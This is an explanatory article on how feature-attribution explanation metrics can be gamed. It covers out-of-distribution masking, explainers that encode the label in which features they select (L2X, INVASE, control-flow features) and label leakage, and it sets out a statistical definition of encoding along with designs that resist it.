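# How Metrics of Explanation Quality Can Be Gamed, and How to Design Robust Explanation Benchmarks

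## What explanation metrics try to measure

Feature attribution methods score the features of a machine learning model's input by their importance to a prediction. The features may be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a review or the lab values in a patient's record. People use these methods when a model is too complicated to interpret directly. For example, a clinician may want to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and a lender in the United States has to give a rejected applicant the main reasons for the rejection. Different methods often highlight different features for the same prediction, so researchers rank the methods with automatic scores, or metrics. The software toolkit Quantus offers more than 30 metrics, according to *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026). Some explanations score high for reasons that have little to do with their quality,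 and understanding how this happens requires knowing what the metrics compute.

### From importance scores to a selection

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, one of the best-known attribution methods. LIME divides an image into patches of similar pixels, makes many copies with random patches greyed out, and records the model's output on each copy. It then fits a simple linear model to those outputs, counting copies close to the original more heavily. Each patch's weight in the linear model is its importance score. In one of the paper's examples, Google's Inception network misclassified an acoustic guitar as an electric one (probability 0.32, against 0.24 for the correct answer). The patches with the highest weights for "electric guitar" covered the fretboard, which makes the mistake easy to understand.

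For text, the features are words. The same team trained a classifier to sort newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and it correctly sorted 94 percent of the held-out test posts. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. The classifier's accuracy was 57.3 percent on a separately collected set of web pages about the two subjects.

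Importance scores are continuous, but most metrics need a definite set of features. The usual conversion keeps the k features with the highest scores, and the value of k is a judgement call. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets, sets k for each dataset to the average number of words that human annotators marked as evidence. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) points out that a small k can miss features that matter, while a large k makes them hard to distinguish from features that do not. Some text models output a set of words directly, without scoring them first.

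A model has to predict a label y, the class, from an input x. An explainer, meaning any method or model that produces explanations, turns x into a selection e(x), a mask with a one for every feature it keeps and a zero for every other feature. If v is the set of kept features, x_v denotes their values. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) treats an explanation as the pair of the mask and these values. For x = [a, b, c] and e(x) = [0, 1, 1], the explanation consists of the mask [0, 1, 1] and the values [b, c]. The explanation needs the mask because a value means little unless we know which feature it belongs to. For example, 110 can be the heart rate of a healthy person, but as a body temperature in degrees Fahrenheit it is almost always fatal. The explainer computes the mask from all of x, including the features it leaves out,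 so the mask can carry information that the values x_v do not.

### The model or the data

An attribution can concern a particular trained model, or it can concern the world that the data came from. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, state the goal for both cases in one equation. The explainer should find a minimal set of features v for which

F(y | x_v) = F(y | x),

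so that the selected values predict the target as well as the whole input does. F may be the trained model, or it may be the population from which the data were drawn.

The choice changes which features receive credit. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows this with Shapley values, a rule from game theory that divides a model's output among the features by averaging what each one adds over all the orders in which the features could become known. The rule doesn't specify how to fill in the features that are still unknown. Interventional Shapley values fill them in without regard to the known ones, while observational Shapley values fill them in with whatever the known ones make likely. For a linear model, the interventional value of feature i is β_i(x_i − μ_i), its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average, so a feature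 with a coefficient of zero gets no credit. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on US health survey data to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They left out body mass index, so its interventional importance was zero, but its observational importance was not, because it correlates with features the model uses.

Each answer suits a different purpose. A rejected loan applicant needs to know about the bank's actual model, and US rules require the stated reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" (quoted in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, a study of credit denials by Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026). In real loan records, when Chen and colleagues reset each applicant's most important features to the average, the predicted risk of default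 fell much faster if they followed the interventional ranking. A cancer biologist looking for genes that drive a drug response, by contrast, has no particular interest in one fitted model. When Chen's team simulated such a response from 40 genes out of 1,000, the observational ranking recovered more of the 40.

Each of these tests favoured the attribution that matched it. Resetting the inputs of a linear model rewards ranking them by coefficient and distance from the mean, which is how the interventional values rank them. A search for causal genes rewards spreading credit over correlated genes. Designing a metric therefore involves deciding what the explanation is for, whether or not the designers realise it.

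### Faithfulness, and why there is usually no answer key

For explanations of models, most metrics are proxies for faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model's prediction depends on. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, give the example of a photograph of a car on a road. If the classifier recognised the car partly by the road, a faithful saliency map highlights the road, but a metric that compares the map with a human-drawn box around the car would count that as an error.

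Results from DeYoung and colleagues suggest that the gap occurs in practice. On movie reviews, they compared LIME with attention weights, the internal weights by which a network combines its representations of words. Attention agreed better with the words that human annotators had marked (0.417 against 0.280 for LIME, while a random ranking scored 0.259). Yet deleting the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the model's confidence more, by 0.187 on average against 0.129 for attention. LIME was barely better than chance at matching human intuition but still seems to have found more of the words that the model needed, although the drop in confidence is itself only a metric.

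Measuring whether explanations help people at their work also doesn't show whether those explanations are faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the explanations had nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

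A classifier's accuracy is easy to check because test data come with labels, but explanations rarely come with correct answers to check against. Human annotators cannot supply them because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, anyone who could state which features a large network used would already understand it and need no explanation. Collecting better data does not solve the problem either, because the correct attribution depends on what the model learned. Zhou and colleagues describe X-ray images from a general hospital and a cancer centre, where most of the cancer cases come from the centre, which stamps a small timestamp in the corner of its images. A model may learn to use the timestamp, or it may ignore it and rely on the tissue alone. Developers cannot tell from the images or labels which model they have, so they cannot tell which attribution is correct. In most real datasets, they would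 not even know that such an artefact was there and would want the attribution to help them find it.

Some models, however, are small enough that we can read off which features they use. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten features for any input, and LIME recovered more than 90 percent of those features. This is evidence that LIME works on small models, but it is weaker evidence about the large networks for which people need it.

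### The families of automatic scores

Without a known correct explanation to compare against, researchers hide some of the features and measure how well a model still predicts. Many explanation methods also work by removing features. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, 2020) described 26 methods, including LIME, as different ways to simulate removing features.

Two choices distinguish most of the resulting scores. The first is whether the experimenter keeps the selected features and hides the rest, or does the reverse. The second is whether the experimenter uses the original model or trains a new one to predict from the altered input. The model that makes this prediction is the evaluator.

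| | Original model reused | New model trained |
|---|---|---|
| **Selected features kept** | sufficiency, insertion | keep-and-retrain, EVAL-X |
| **Selected features removed** | comprehensiveness, deletion | remove-and-retrain (ROAR) |

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced deletion and insertion for images. Deletion blanks out pixels from most to least important and plots the probability of the predicted class along the way. A steep fall, and so a small area under the curve, counts as good. Insertion starts from a blurred image and restores pixels in the same order, so a large area counts as good. In the right-hand column, remove-and-retrain fits a new model to data without the highlighted features, and EVAL-X uses an evaluator trained on random subsets of features. The columns also differ in what they measure. Scores that reuse the original model describe that model. But as Hsia, Pruthi and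 colleagues (2023) observe in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, a retrained model is no longer the one anyone set out to explain, and its accuracy mostly tells us about the data.

A few metrics do not fit the table because they test the importance numbers themselves. Infidelity, for instance, randomly perturbs the input and takes the squared difference between the change in output that the attributions predict and the actual change.

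Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are simple enough to write out. Let ŷ be the class that the model f predicts for x, and let f(ŷ | z) be the probability that f assigns to ŷ when its input is z. Write x∖v for the input without the selected features. Then

sufficiency = f(ŷ | x_v) − f(ŷ | x)

comprehensiveness = f(ŷ | x) − f(ŷ | x∖v)

Higher is better for both scores under the convention of Hsia and colleagues. DeYoung and colleagues, who proposed the scores for their benchmark, reversed the subtraction for sufficiency, so lower sufficiency scores were better in their version.

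Hsia and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a two-sentence review, "I like this movie. The acting is great." The model's confidence in "positive" is 0.7 on the full review and 0.4 without the selected words. Comprehensiveness is the drop in confidence, 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. If the selected words alone gave a confidence of 0.6, sufficiency would be 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1, a small loss. The original confidence also limits both scores. When it is 0.7, comprehensiveness cannot exceed 0.7 and sufficiency cannot exceed 0.3. The two maxima always add up to 1.

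The two formulas can give the same explanation very different scores. Zhou and colleagues argue against removal-based scores with a model that computes the logical OR of two inputs, both switched on. If an explanation selects only one input, sufficiency is at its maximum because that input alone reproduces the full output, but comprehensiveness is zero because removing it changes nothing. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two scores can even rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. They trace this to an ambiguity in the explanations, since highlighting words can mean either that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to support it. Only the second meaning is true in the OR example.

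Scores based on removing features also depend on how the gaps are filled. A model that needs a complete image cannot take one with holes, so every removal requires an imputation, a rule for filling in the missing features, for example with grey or a blur. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites an experiment in which the ranking of six attribution methods changed with the imputation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) concludes that no single metric is authoritative and recommends reporting several, along with their disagreements. This is good practice, but it offers limited protection when one trick raises several scores at once.

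### Shortcuts in a metric

A shortcut in a metric is a way to raise an explanation's score without improving the property that the score stands for. The explanation may even become worse. The conflict between sufficiency and comprehensiveness in the OR example is not a shortcut, because both scores describe the model correctly. Hsia and colleagues treat shortcuts as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. Researchers can end up using a shortcut unintentionally, because training an explainer to maximise a score can lead to the shortcut if it is the easiest way to a high value.

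A shortcut in a metric is easy to confuse with a shortcut that a model learns, such as the timestamp on the X-rays. The first is a flaw in the measurement, and it can inflate an explanation's score even when the model is sound. Ribeiro and colleagues gave an example of the second when they deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it called an animal a wolf whenever the background was snowy or light. They then showed some of its predictions to 27 people. Before seeing any explanations, 10 trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue; after seeing LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The explanations were good because they exposed the classifier's shortcut.

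An explainer has access to the whole input when it selects features, so its selection can encode the class and give the evaluator a shortcut. Jethani and colleagues show an explainer that keeps only one pixel of a handwritten digit, and the model trained alongside it predicts the digit from that pixel with 96 percent accuracy.

If a metric blanks out the highlighted pixels and trains a new model on the rest, the blank region may still have the outline of the object, and the new model can learn to infer the class from that shape.

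The remaining route is the model's response to masked inputs. An image with most of its pixels blanked is out-of-distribution, meaning it is unlike the images the model was trained on, so the model's output may have little to do with how it handles ordinary images. Petsiuk and colleagues noticed that this can cause errors unintentionally. When they restored pixels on a plain canvas, a classifier could mistake an oval restored area for a balloon. Hsia and colleagues exploited the problem deliberately, with a program that detects when words are missing from a review and changes the model's confidence only then. In the example above, the confidence without the selected words would drop from 0.4 to 0, raising comprehensiveness from 0.3 to 0.7, while the prediction for the full review and the highlighted words would stay the same.

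## How an explainer's choice of features can give away the label

When an explainer encodes the label, its choice of features gives more information about the label than the values of those features do, so the features themselves need not be informative. Encoding mostly arises when an explainer and the model that evaluates its selections are trained together. Label leakage is a different problem that affects methods that explain one class at a time, including LIME.

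### Training a selector and a predictor together

LIME has to query a model thousands of times to explain a single input. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) proposed doing most of the computation once, by training a neural network that then selects features in one pass. The method, L2X, has two networks. The selector reads the whole input and picks k features, with k set by the user. The predictor receives the input with the unselected features set to zero and predicts the label, which can be the true label or the output of a model being explained. Training adjusts both networks at once to make the predictions more accurate. *INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and Schaar) kept this arrangement but let the number of selected features vary between inputs.

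Jethani and colleagues write both methods as one objective. The two networks together maximise the average of

log q(y | m(x, v)) − λR(v)

Here m(x, v) is the input with all features hidden except the selected ones, v, and q is the probability the predictor gives to the correct label. R is a penalty that grows with the number of selected features, and λ sets its weight. In INVASE, R is that number. L2X needs no penalty because k already limits how many features it selects.

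Chen and colleagues derived the objective from mutual information, which measures how much knowing the selected features reduces uncertainty about the label. The derivation is sound for a set of features fixed in advance. On average, no predictor can then beat F(y | x_v), the true distribution of the label given the values of those features, so a high score means that the values are informative. But the selector chooses the set based on x, and the predictor's input shows which features were chosen. The choice is then extra evidence about the label, so the predictor can do better than the values alone would allow. Covert notes that the information-theoretic reading of L2X holds only if the predictor's output equals F(y | x_v), but the objective does not require this.

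The selector and predictor can develop a code gradually. Suppose early in training, the selector happens to pick a certain pixel slightly more often for images of a 3. The predictor can then reduce its errors by treating that pixel's visibility as a sign of a 3. This rewards the selector for picking the pixel in more images of a 3, which makes the sign more reliable.

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Two independent features are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label is their sum. Predicting the label with certainty should require both features. The following selections avoid that:

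| Input (x₁, x₂) | What the selector shows | Label | Probability of the label, judging by the shown value alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | x₁ = 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| (0, 1) | x₂ = 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| (1, 0) | x₂ = 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| (0, 0) | nothing | 0 | 1/4 |

Each row looks different to the predictor, so it can learn to predict the label correctly every time. The selector has hidden 62.5 percent of the feature values, and the explanations appear short and perfectly predictive. Someone who read only the shown values would have to guess the label. The predictor can also work out the hidden values, because each selection occurs for only one input.

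### How much one pixel can say

Images in MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, are 28 pixels wide and 28 high. A selector that keeps exactly one pixel has 784 possible choices, so its choice can carry about 9.6 bits of information. Identifying one of the ten digits takes only about 3.3 bits. A selector that keeps two pixels has 306,936 possible choices.

Jethani and colleagues prove that such a code is optimal for the joint objective. Their lemma assumes that the input fully determines the label, that there are no more classes than features, and that the penalty rises with every added feature. Under these conditions, the best selector never keeps more than one feature. The selector can classify the input itself and then keep feature 1 for class 1, feature 2 for class 2, and so on. The predictor can then identify the class from which feature is visible, so it makes no mistakes.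 A selector that keeps two or more features cannot be more accurate, and it incurs a larger penalty.

The problem remains when the label is uncertain even given the full input, as real labels often are. A second result in the same paper shows that each possible selection can encode a probability for every class instead of a single class. For a disease that a patient either has or doesn't have, 101 possible selections are enough to report the risk to the nearest percent, and choosing one pixel out of 784 allows 784.

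These results describe the optimum, which real training may not reach, so Jethani's team tested L2X and INVASE in practice by training them on 60,000 MNIST images. For each method, they chose the setting that selected the fewest pixels while keeping accuracy within 5 percent of the 97.8 percent scored by a model that sees the full image. For L2X, that setting selected a single pixel. They then gave the selections to a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, which had been trained on randomly masked images and not on the selectors' choices.

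The comparison also included two other explainers, REAL-X and BASE-X. REAL-X trains its predictor on random selections, so the predictor cannot learn a code from the selector. As a control, BASE-X uses the same optimisation technique as REAL-X but trains the selector and predictor jointly.

| Explainer | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of the separate evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
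| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Random guessing among ten digits would be right about 10 percent of the time, so the pixel that L2X selected was almost useless to anyone who did not know the code. This problem could not be seen in the accuracy of L2X's own predictor, which was the highest of the four. BASE-X lost far more accuracy than REAL-X, so joint training seems to be the cause. BASE-X often selected only a few pixels or none at all for the digits 1 and 7, and even a blank image can encode a label.

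L2X's result clearly demonstrates encoding, but INVASE's is harder to interpret. INVASE mostly selected the same pixels for every digit, which Jethani's team attribute to poor optimisation with so many features. Selections that hardly vary cannot encode much about the label. Some of the fall from 93.1 to 50.3 percent may therefore come from poorly chosen pixels that INVASE's own predictor had learned to use well, or from errors in the evaluator, which must handle an enormous number of possible selections.

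The results in L2X's original paper suggest that it does not always encode the label in its choice of features. Chen and colleagues fed the masked inputs to the original classifier, which had never trained with the selector and so could not have learned a code from it. On images of 3s and 8s, with only four of 49 patches kept, the classifier's prediction matched its prediction for the full image 95.8 percent of the time. On movie reviews, ten selected words were enough to produce the same prediction as the full review in over 90 percent of cases, and people who saw only those words agreed with the classifier in 84.4 percent of cases.

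Those selections contained useful evidence, at least when L2X could keep several features. But the test on reviews does not rule out every kind of encoding. A selector that has already classified a mixed review as positive can pick out only the words of praise. A classifier or a human reader would then also label the review positive without knowing any code, although the selected words would make it seem less mixed than it is.

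### Features that decide which other features matter

Encoding can also hide a single important feature in an otherwise correct explanation. This happens with control-flow features, which determine which other features matter for the label. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting death among patients who arrive at hospital with chest pain. If troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, doctors need cardiac imaging to judge how severe the disease is. If it is normal, the pain may be unrelated to the heart, and a chest X-ray may be more informative.

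A jointly trained selector can show the predictor the cardiac imaging for the first group and the X-ray for the second, and leave out troponin for both. The predictor can then infer a patient's group from which input it receives. Predictions stay accurate, but a clinician reading the explanations would conclude that troponin plays no part in the predictions.

The second lemma generalises the example. It assumes that the label depends on the input through a decision tree. Some features, called control-flow features, appear only at the branching points, and each leaf, or end point, uses its own distinct set of features to produce the label. A selector could keep both the control-flow features and the leaf's features, or only the leaf's features. Since no two leaves use the same set, the leaf's features alone identify the leaf, and the predictor does equally well with either selection. The smaller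 selection incurs a smaller penalty, so the optimal selector leaves out the control-flow features.

Jethani's team tested this on three synthetic datasets with eleven independent features, where the sign of x₁₁ determines which other features produce the label. In S1, for example, the label depends on x₁ and x₂ when x₁₁ is negative, and on x₃ to x₆ otherwise. Since x₁₁ matters for every input, a correct explainer would select it every time. The table shows the share of inputs for which each explainer selected x₁₁.

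| Dataset | L2X | INVASE | BASE-X | REAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 24.3% | 41.1% | 35.0% | 100% |
| S2 | 31.2% | 47.2% | 24.5% | 100% |
| S3 | 61.5% | 37.6% | 27.2% | 100% |

According to the lemma, the jointly trained methods should never select x₁₁ at the optimum. INVASE sometimes did, probably because its training stopped short of the optimum. L2X is not penalized for selecting extra features within its limit. On S3, each branch uses four features and L2X could select five, so it could include x₁₁ without dropping a feature it needed. This may be why L2X selected x₁₁ most often on S3.

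These omissions are much harder to notice than the one-pixel explanations. On S1, INVASE's own predictor was slightly more accurate than REAL-X's (71.3 against 70.1 percent), even though INVASE left out the control-flow feature more than half the time. With the separate evaluator, REAL-X was more accurate, but the gap was still small (68.6 against 66.8 percent). Only 1.3 percent of the features that INVASE selected on S1 were irrelevant, so checking them one by one would have revealed almost nothing wrong.

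A benchmark with known answers can still miss the problem if it summarises the results badly. Chen and colleagues included a control-flow feature in one of their own synthetic tests, where five of ten features mattered for each input. They reported the median rank that each method gave these five features, and L2X did best. But if a method ranks the control-flow feature last and the other four first to fourth, the five ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and their median is 3, the same as for a perfect ranking.

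### Explainers that are told which class to explain

The selectors in L2X and INVASE receive the input but not its label. Many popular methods also require a class to explain. LIME, for example, can explain why a photograph might show an electric guitar and, separately, why it might show an acoustic one. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) calls such methods class-dependent. Its examples include SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and Grad-CAM, which uses gradients inside an image network to locate evidence for a class.

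A class-dependent method gives high scores to features that make the chosen class more likely and low scores to features that count against it. Keeping only the top-scored features therefore removes the evidence against that class. Suppose a hospital's discharge summary contains the phrase "denies chest pain", and the full text implies a 55 percent chance of readmission. An explanation of "readmitted" might omit "denies", which could make the chance appear to be 80 percent.

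Researchers who evaluate explanations on labelled test data may ask for an explanation of the true label. This gives the explainer information that is not in the input, and Jethani and colleagues prove that the selected features can then predict the label better than the full input does. In their example, x₁ is a random number between 0 and 1, x₂ is always 1/2, and the label is 1 with probability (x₁ + x₂)/2. Suppose x₁ is 0.2, so the probability of a 1 is 0.35. If the label is 1, the explainer shows only x₂. Since x₂ never changes, it gives no information about the label, and the probability of a 1 rises to 0.5. If the label is 0, the explainer shows only x₁, and the probability of a 0 stays at 0.65. The selected feature never gives the true label a lower probability than the full input does, and sometimes gives it a higher one.

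Label leakage involves no code. An evaluator will score the explanation too highly even if it was never trained on the explainer's choices and reads the selected values correctly. The training method that protects against L2X's one-pixel code therefore does not protect against label leakage.

One remedy is to have the method explain the class that the model predicts. The prediction is computed from the input, so it gives the explainer no outside information. Jethani's team prove that explanations based on the input alone cannot, on average, predict the label better than the full input does. Encoding therefore differs from label leakage, because an encoder like L2X can at best match the full input with suspiciously few features, while an explainer that knows the true label can surpass it.

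The guarantee holds only on average, however, and an individual explanation can still exaggerate the probability of the predicted class. In the paper's example, a model with two binary features always predicts the same class. When both features are 0, the true probability of that class is 0.5, but the probability given only the second feature is 0.9. A clinician who reads only the highlighted parts of a patient's notes could miss findings that point away from the predicted outcome but matter for the patient's care.

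### Explaining the whole forecast

Jethani and colleagues propose distribution-aware methods, which try to preserve the model's probabilities for all classes at once. Their method SHAP-KL values a set of features v at

−D(p(y | x) ‖ p(y | x_v))

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The value is zero when the selected features give the same forecast as the full input, and negative otherwise. SHAP-KL then computes Shapley values from it, so a feature earns credit for bringing the forecast closer to the full one, whichever class it supports. If the model gives a patient a 55 percent chance of readmission, a selection that suggests 80 percent loses value, just as one that suggests 30 percent does. FastSHAP-KL trains a network to produce these scores in a single pass.

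The team compared three distribution-aware methods (these two and REAL-X) with seven class-dependent ones on three clinical tasks. The tasks were detecting a conduction fault in electrocardiograms, grading diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, and predicting readmission within 30 days from discharge summaries. For each method, they revealed the top-scored features step by step to an evaluator trained on randomly masked inputs, and recorded the log-probability it gave the true label.

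When the class-dependent methods received the true label, many of them scored higher with a subset of the features than with the full input on all three tasks. This could be an evaluator error, as the evaluator might handle short inputs better. The distribution-aware methods provide a check, because any apparent improvement they show over the full input must be an error. FastSHAP-KL scored slightly above the full-input level on the retinal images, as did SHAP-KL on the discharge summaries. The class-dependent methods exceeded that level by more, so leakage probably explains most of their gains.

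The results were more mixed when the class-dependent methods explained the predicted class. The most direct comparisons are between SHAP-S and SHAP-KL, and between FastSHAP and FastSHAP-KL. The methods in each pair differ mainly in that the first explains one class and the second explains the whole forecast. The scores below are log-probabilities averaged over feature selections of different sizes, so values closer to zero are better.

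| Task | SHAP-S | SHAP-KL | FastSHAP | FastSHAP-KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrocardiograms | −0.095 | −0.073 | −0.088 | −0.075 |
| Retinal images | −1.623 | −1.596 | −1.851 | −1.400 |
| Discharge summaries | −0.614 | −0.618 | −0.627 | −0.634 |

The distribution-aware version scored higher in both comparisons on the electrocardiograms and on the retinal images, though SHAP-KL's lead on the retinal images was within the margin of error. It scored lower in both comparisons on the discharge summaries, where all the methods scored between −0.614 and −0.635, not much better than a coin flip (−0.693). On CIFAR-10, a set of everyday photographs in ten classes, SHAP-KL scored well above SHAP-S (−1.008 against −1.461).

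The choice of score favours distribution-aware methods. Jethani's team prove that, among explainers without access to the true label, the one with the best possible score on this metric is distribution-aware. Even so, being distribution-aware does not guarantee a good explanation in practice. REAL-X, a distribution-aware method, had the best score of all ten methods on the electrocardiograms (−0.068), just ahead of the class-dependent Grad-CAM (−0.069), but came second to last on the retinal images. Its training failed on the discharge summaries.

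Class-dependent methods are also appropriate for some questions. A chemist who wants to know which parts of a molecule help it inhibit a bacterium needs evidence for that one outcome. The problem arises when people read the evidence for one class as a summary of the whole case. They could correct for this by looking at the explanations for the other classes too, but Jethani's team doubts that busy users will.

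### Whether newer explainers still have these problems

Several explainers now include protections against encoding, but researchers still find it in jointly trained systems. Oosterhuis and colleagues concluded in 2024 that no existing method of this kind could guarantee selections free of hidden information. Their alternative selects features in rounds and cannot undo a selection. Each choice depends only on the values revealed in earlier rounds, so a feature that is still hidden cannot influence it.

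Joint training is also common in text classification, where a generator selects words as the rationale for a label and a predictor infers the label from those words. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) warns that this cooperation can produce spurious correlations even in clean datasets. It models a text as a real rationale plus trivial patterns unrelated to the label. A generator with access to the full text could select one trivial pattern for positive reviews and another for negative ones. The patterns would then predict the label among the selected words, although they do not in the full texts.

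In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) extend the analysis of control-flow features, which they call switch features. Suppose that a café's profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate when the temperature is below 20°C, and on coffee, iced coffee and iced tea when it is warmer. The selector can show the temperature on cold days and replace it with zero on warm ones. The predictor learns that a zero means warm weather, and the explanations for warm days leave the temperature out. Unlike the omission in the troponin example, this trick would work even if the same products mattered in both kinds of weather, because the zero itself signals that the day is warm.

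Ellinson and colleagues derive a minimum rate at which explainers that exploit such a code will fail to identify the important feature. In their experiments, the observed rate was often close to this minimum. This is strong evidence that the failure is systematic, but the evidence mostly concerns an old design. They compare their own explainer most closely with three earlier ones, and list L2X and INVASE as vulnerable and REAL-X as safe.

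Their own method, Hide&Seek, still trains the two networks jointly but replaces each hidden feature with a random draw from that feature's own distribution, so the predictor has no fixed filler value to recognise. The team found no leakage in their experiments, including some with highly correlated features. A strict guarantee against leakage would require drawing the hidden values from their distribution given the visible ones, which is difficult to model. Because Hide&Seek draws each feature independently, it can produce unlikely combinations, such as high sales of hot chocolate on a very hot day. A predictor that had learned which combinations are realistic could in principle still tell which values were replaced.

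## A statistical definition of encoding

Researchers described encoding under several names before anyone defined it. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) discussed it in text classification as "degeneration". Jethani and colleagues described the one-pixel code and the missing control-flow features in 2021. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) called it the EPITE problem and did not separate it from mask leakage. These accounts make the known examples easy to recognise, but there was no general test for a new explainer until Puli and colleagues provided one in 2024.

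### What a reader learns from an explanation

One of their examples has three features, a, b and c, each an independent fair coin flip with value 0 or 1. When c is 1, the label y copies a with probability 0.9 and takes the opposite value otherwise. When c is 0, y copies b in the same way, so c is a control-flow feature. The explainer shows only a when c is 1 and only b when c is 0, so it never shows c.

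Suppose the explanation is a = 1. Someone who knows only that a is 1 has to allow for both values of c. If c is 1, then y is 1 with probability 0.9. If c is 0, then y follows b, which is hidden, so the probability is 0.5. Each case is equally likely, so the overall probability is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7.

But the explainer shows a only when c is 1. Someone who knows this can rule out the second case and put the probability at 0.9. The value of a is the same either way, so the increase from 0.7 to 0.9 comes entirely from the explainer's choice to show it.

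In general, a reader learns two things from an explanation: the values of the selected features, x_v, and the fact that the explainer selected v. Let E_v be 1 if the explainer selects exactly the set v for this input, and 0 if it selects anything else. Seeing the explanation is the same as knowing x_v and knowing that E_v = 1, so

P(y | explanation) = P(y | x_v, E_v = 1).

The values alone give P(y | x_v), which may differ from P(y | x_v, E_v). Puli and colleagues call an explainer encoding if, for a set of explanations that occurs with positive probability, y still depends on E_v once we know x_v.

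Because the definition requires positive probability, inputs that never occur cannot make an explainer count as encoding. An explainer can count as encoding even when many of its explanations are fine. The selector in the café example counts, although it encodes only on warm days, when it hides the temperature. The definition is all-or-nothing, so it puts an explainer that encodes on one input in a thousand in the same class as one that encodes on every input.

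### When the selection adds information

Puli and colleagues prove that the definition is equivalent to two conditions, which are easier to check. The shown values must leave some doubt about whether the explainer would select those features:

P(E_v = 1 | x_v) < 1.

The selection must also make a difference to the label:

P(y | x_v, E_v = 1) ≠ P(y | x_v, E_v = 0).

Both hold in the coin example. Given a = 1, the explainer selects a only half the time, and y is 1 with probability 0.9 when it does and 0.5 when it does not.

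An explainer can avoid encoding by failing either condition. If it shows c together with the coin that y copies, the first condition fails, because anyone who sees c = 1 knows that the other coin shown must be a. If it chooses between a and b by tossing a fourth coin unrelated to the label, the second condition fails, because the reader learns nothing about y from the choice, even though they can't predict it.

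The table compares several explainers on the coin example. The probabilities are for y = 1.

| What the explainer shows | Sample explanation | Probability from the values alone | Probability given the selection too | Encoding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coin that y copies | a = 1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Always a | a = 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | No |
| Always c | c = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| a or b, by an unrelated toss | a = 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | No |
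| c and the coin that y copies | a = 1, c = 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | No |

An explainer that always shows c is useless, because y is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the value of c. It still passes the test, because a selection that never changes cannot carry information. Passing therefore rules out encoding but doesn't show that an explanation is good.

One of Puli and colleagues' own examples of encoding fails the first condition. They argue that an explanation based on the attention weights of a small model encodes. The model attends to feature 1 when feature 3 is +1, and to feature 2 when feature 3 is −1. In the data they specify, feature 1 is always 1 or 2 when feature 3 is +1 and always 0 when feature 3 is −1, so anyone shown feature 1 can work out feature 3 and therefore the selection. The same is true of feature 2. Attention weights could still encode on data where the first two features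 do not reveal the third.

### Three forms of encoding

Puli and colleagues show that the definition covers three kinds of encoding that earlier work had described informally.

In position-based encoding, the information lies in which feature the explainer picks, so the selected values can be worthless. Suppose a doctor wants to know which observations distinguish bacterial pneumonia from a common cold. An explainer reads the whole record, then highlights the patient's height if pneumonia is likely and the patient's hair colour if it is not. Neither feature is relevant to the diagnosis, but anyone who knows the code can diagnose patients as accurately as a model that sees all their symptoms and lab results. L2X's single-pixel explanations of handwritten digits are another example.

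In prediction-based encoding, the explainer first works out the label and then picks a feature that seems to support it. The team's example uses movie reviews of two forms. One begins "My day was terrible, but the movie was" and ends with "good" or "not great". The other calls the movie "not great" or "terrible" and adds that the day was not great. Suppose the four reviews are equally common, and a review is positive only if it calls the movie good. "Terrible" is the fourth word in three of the four reviews, and two of those three are negative, so given that word alone, the probability that the review is negative is two-thirds.

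Now suppose the explainer selects "terrible" in the two negative reviews that contain it, and "good" in the positive one. Whenever it shows "terrible", the verdict is always negative, even though in one of these reviews the word describes the reviewer's day, not the film. Unlike height or hair colour, "terrible" is real evidence of a bad review, so the explanation looks reasonable, but the selection makes that evidence look stronger than it is.

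An explainer that picks the feature that best supports the prediction doesn't always encode. The team's proof relies on several assumptions, including that the selected feature's value doesn't determine whether the explainer would have selected it.

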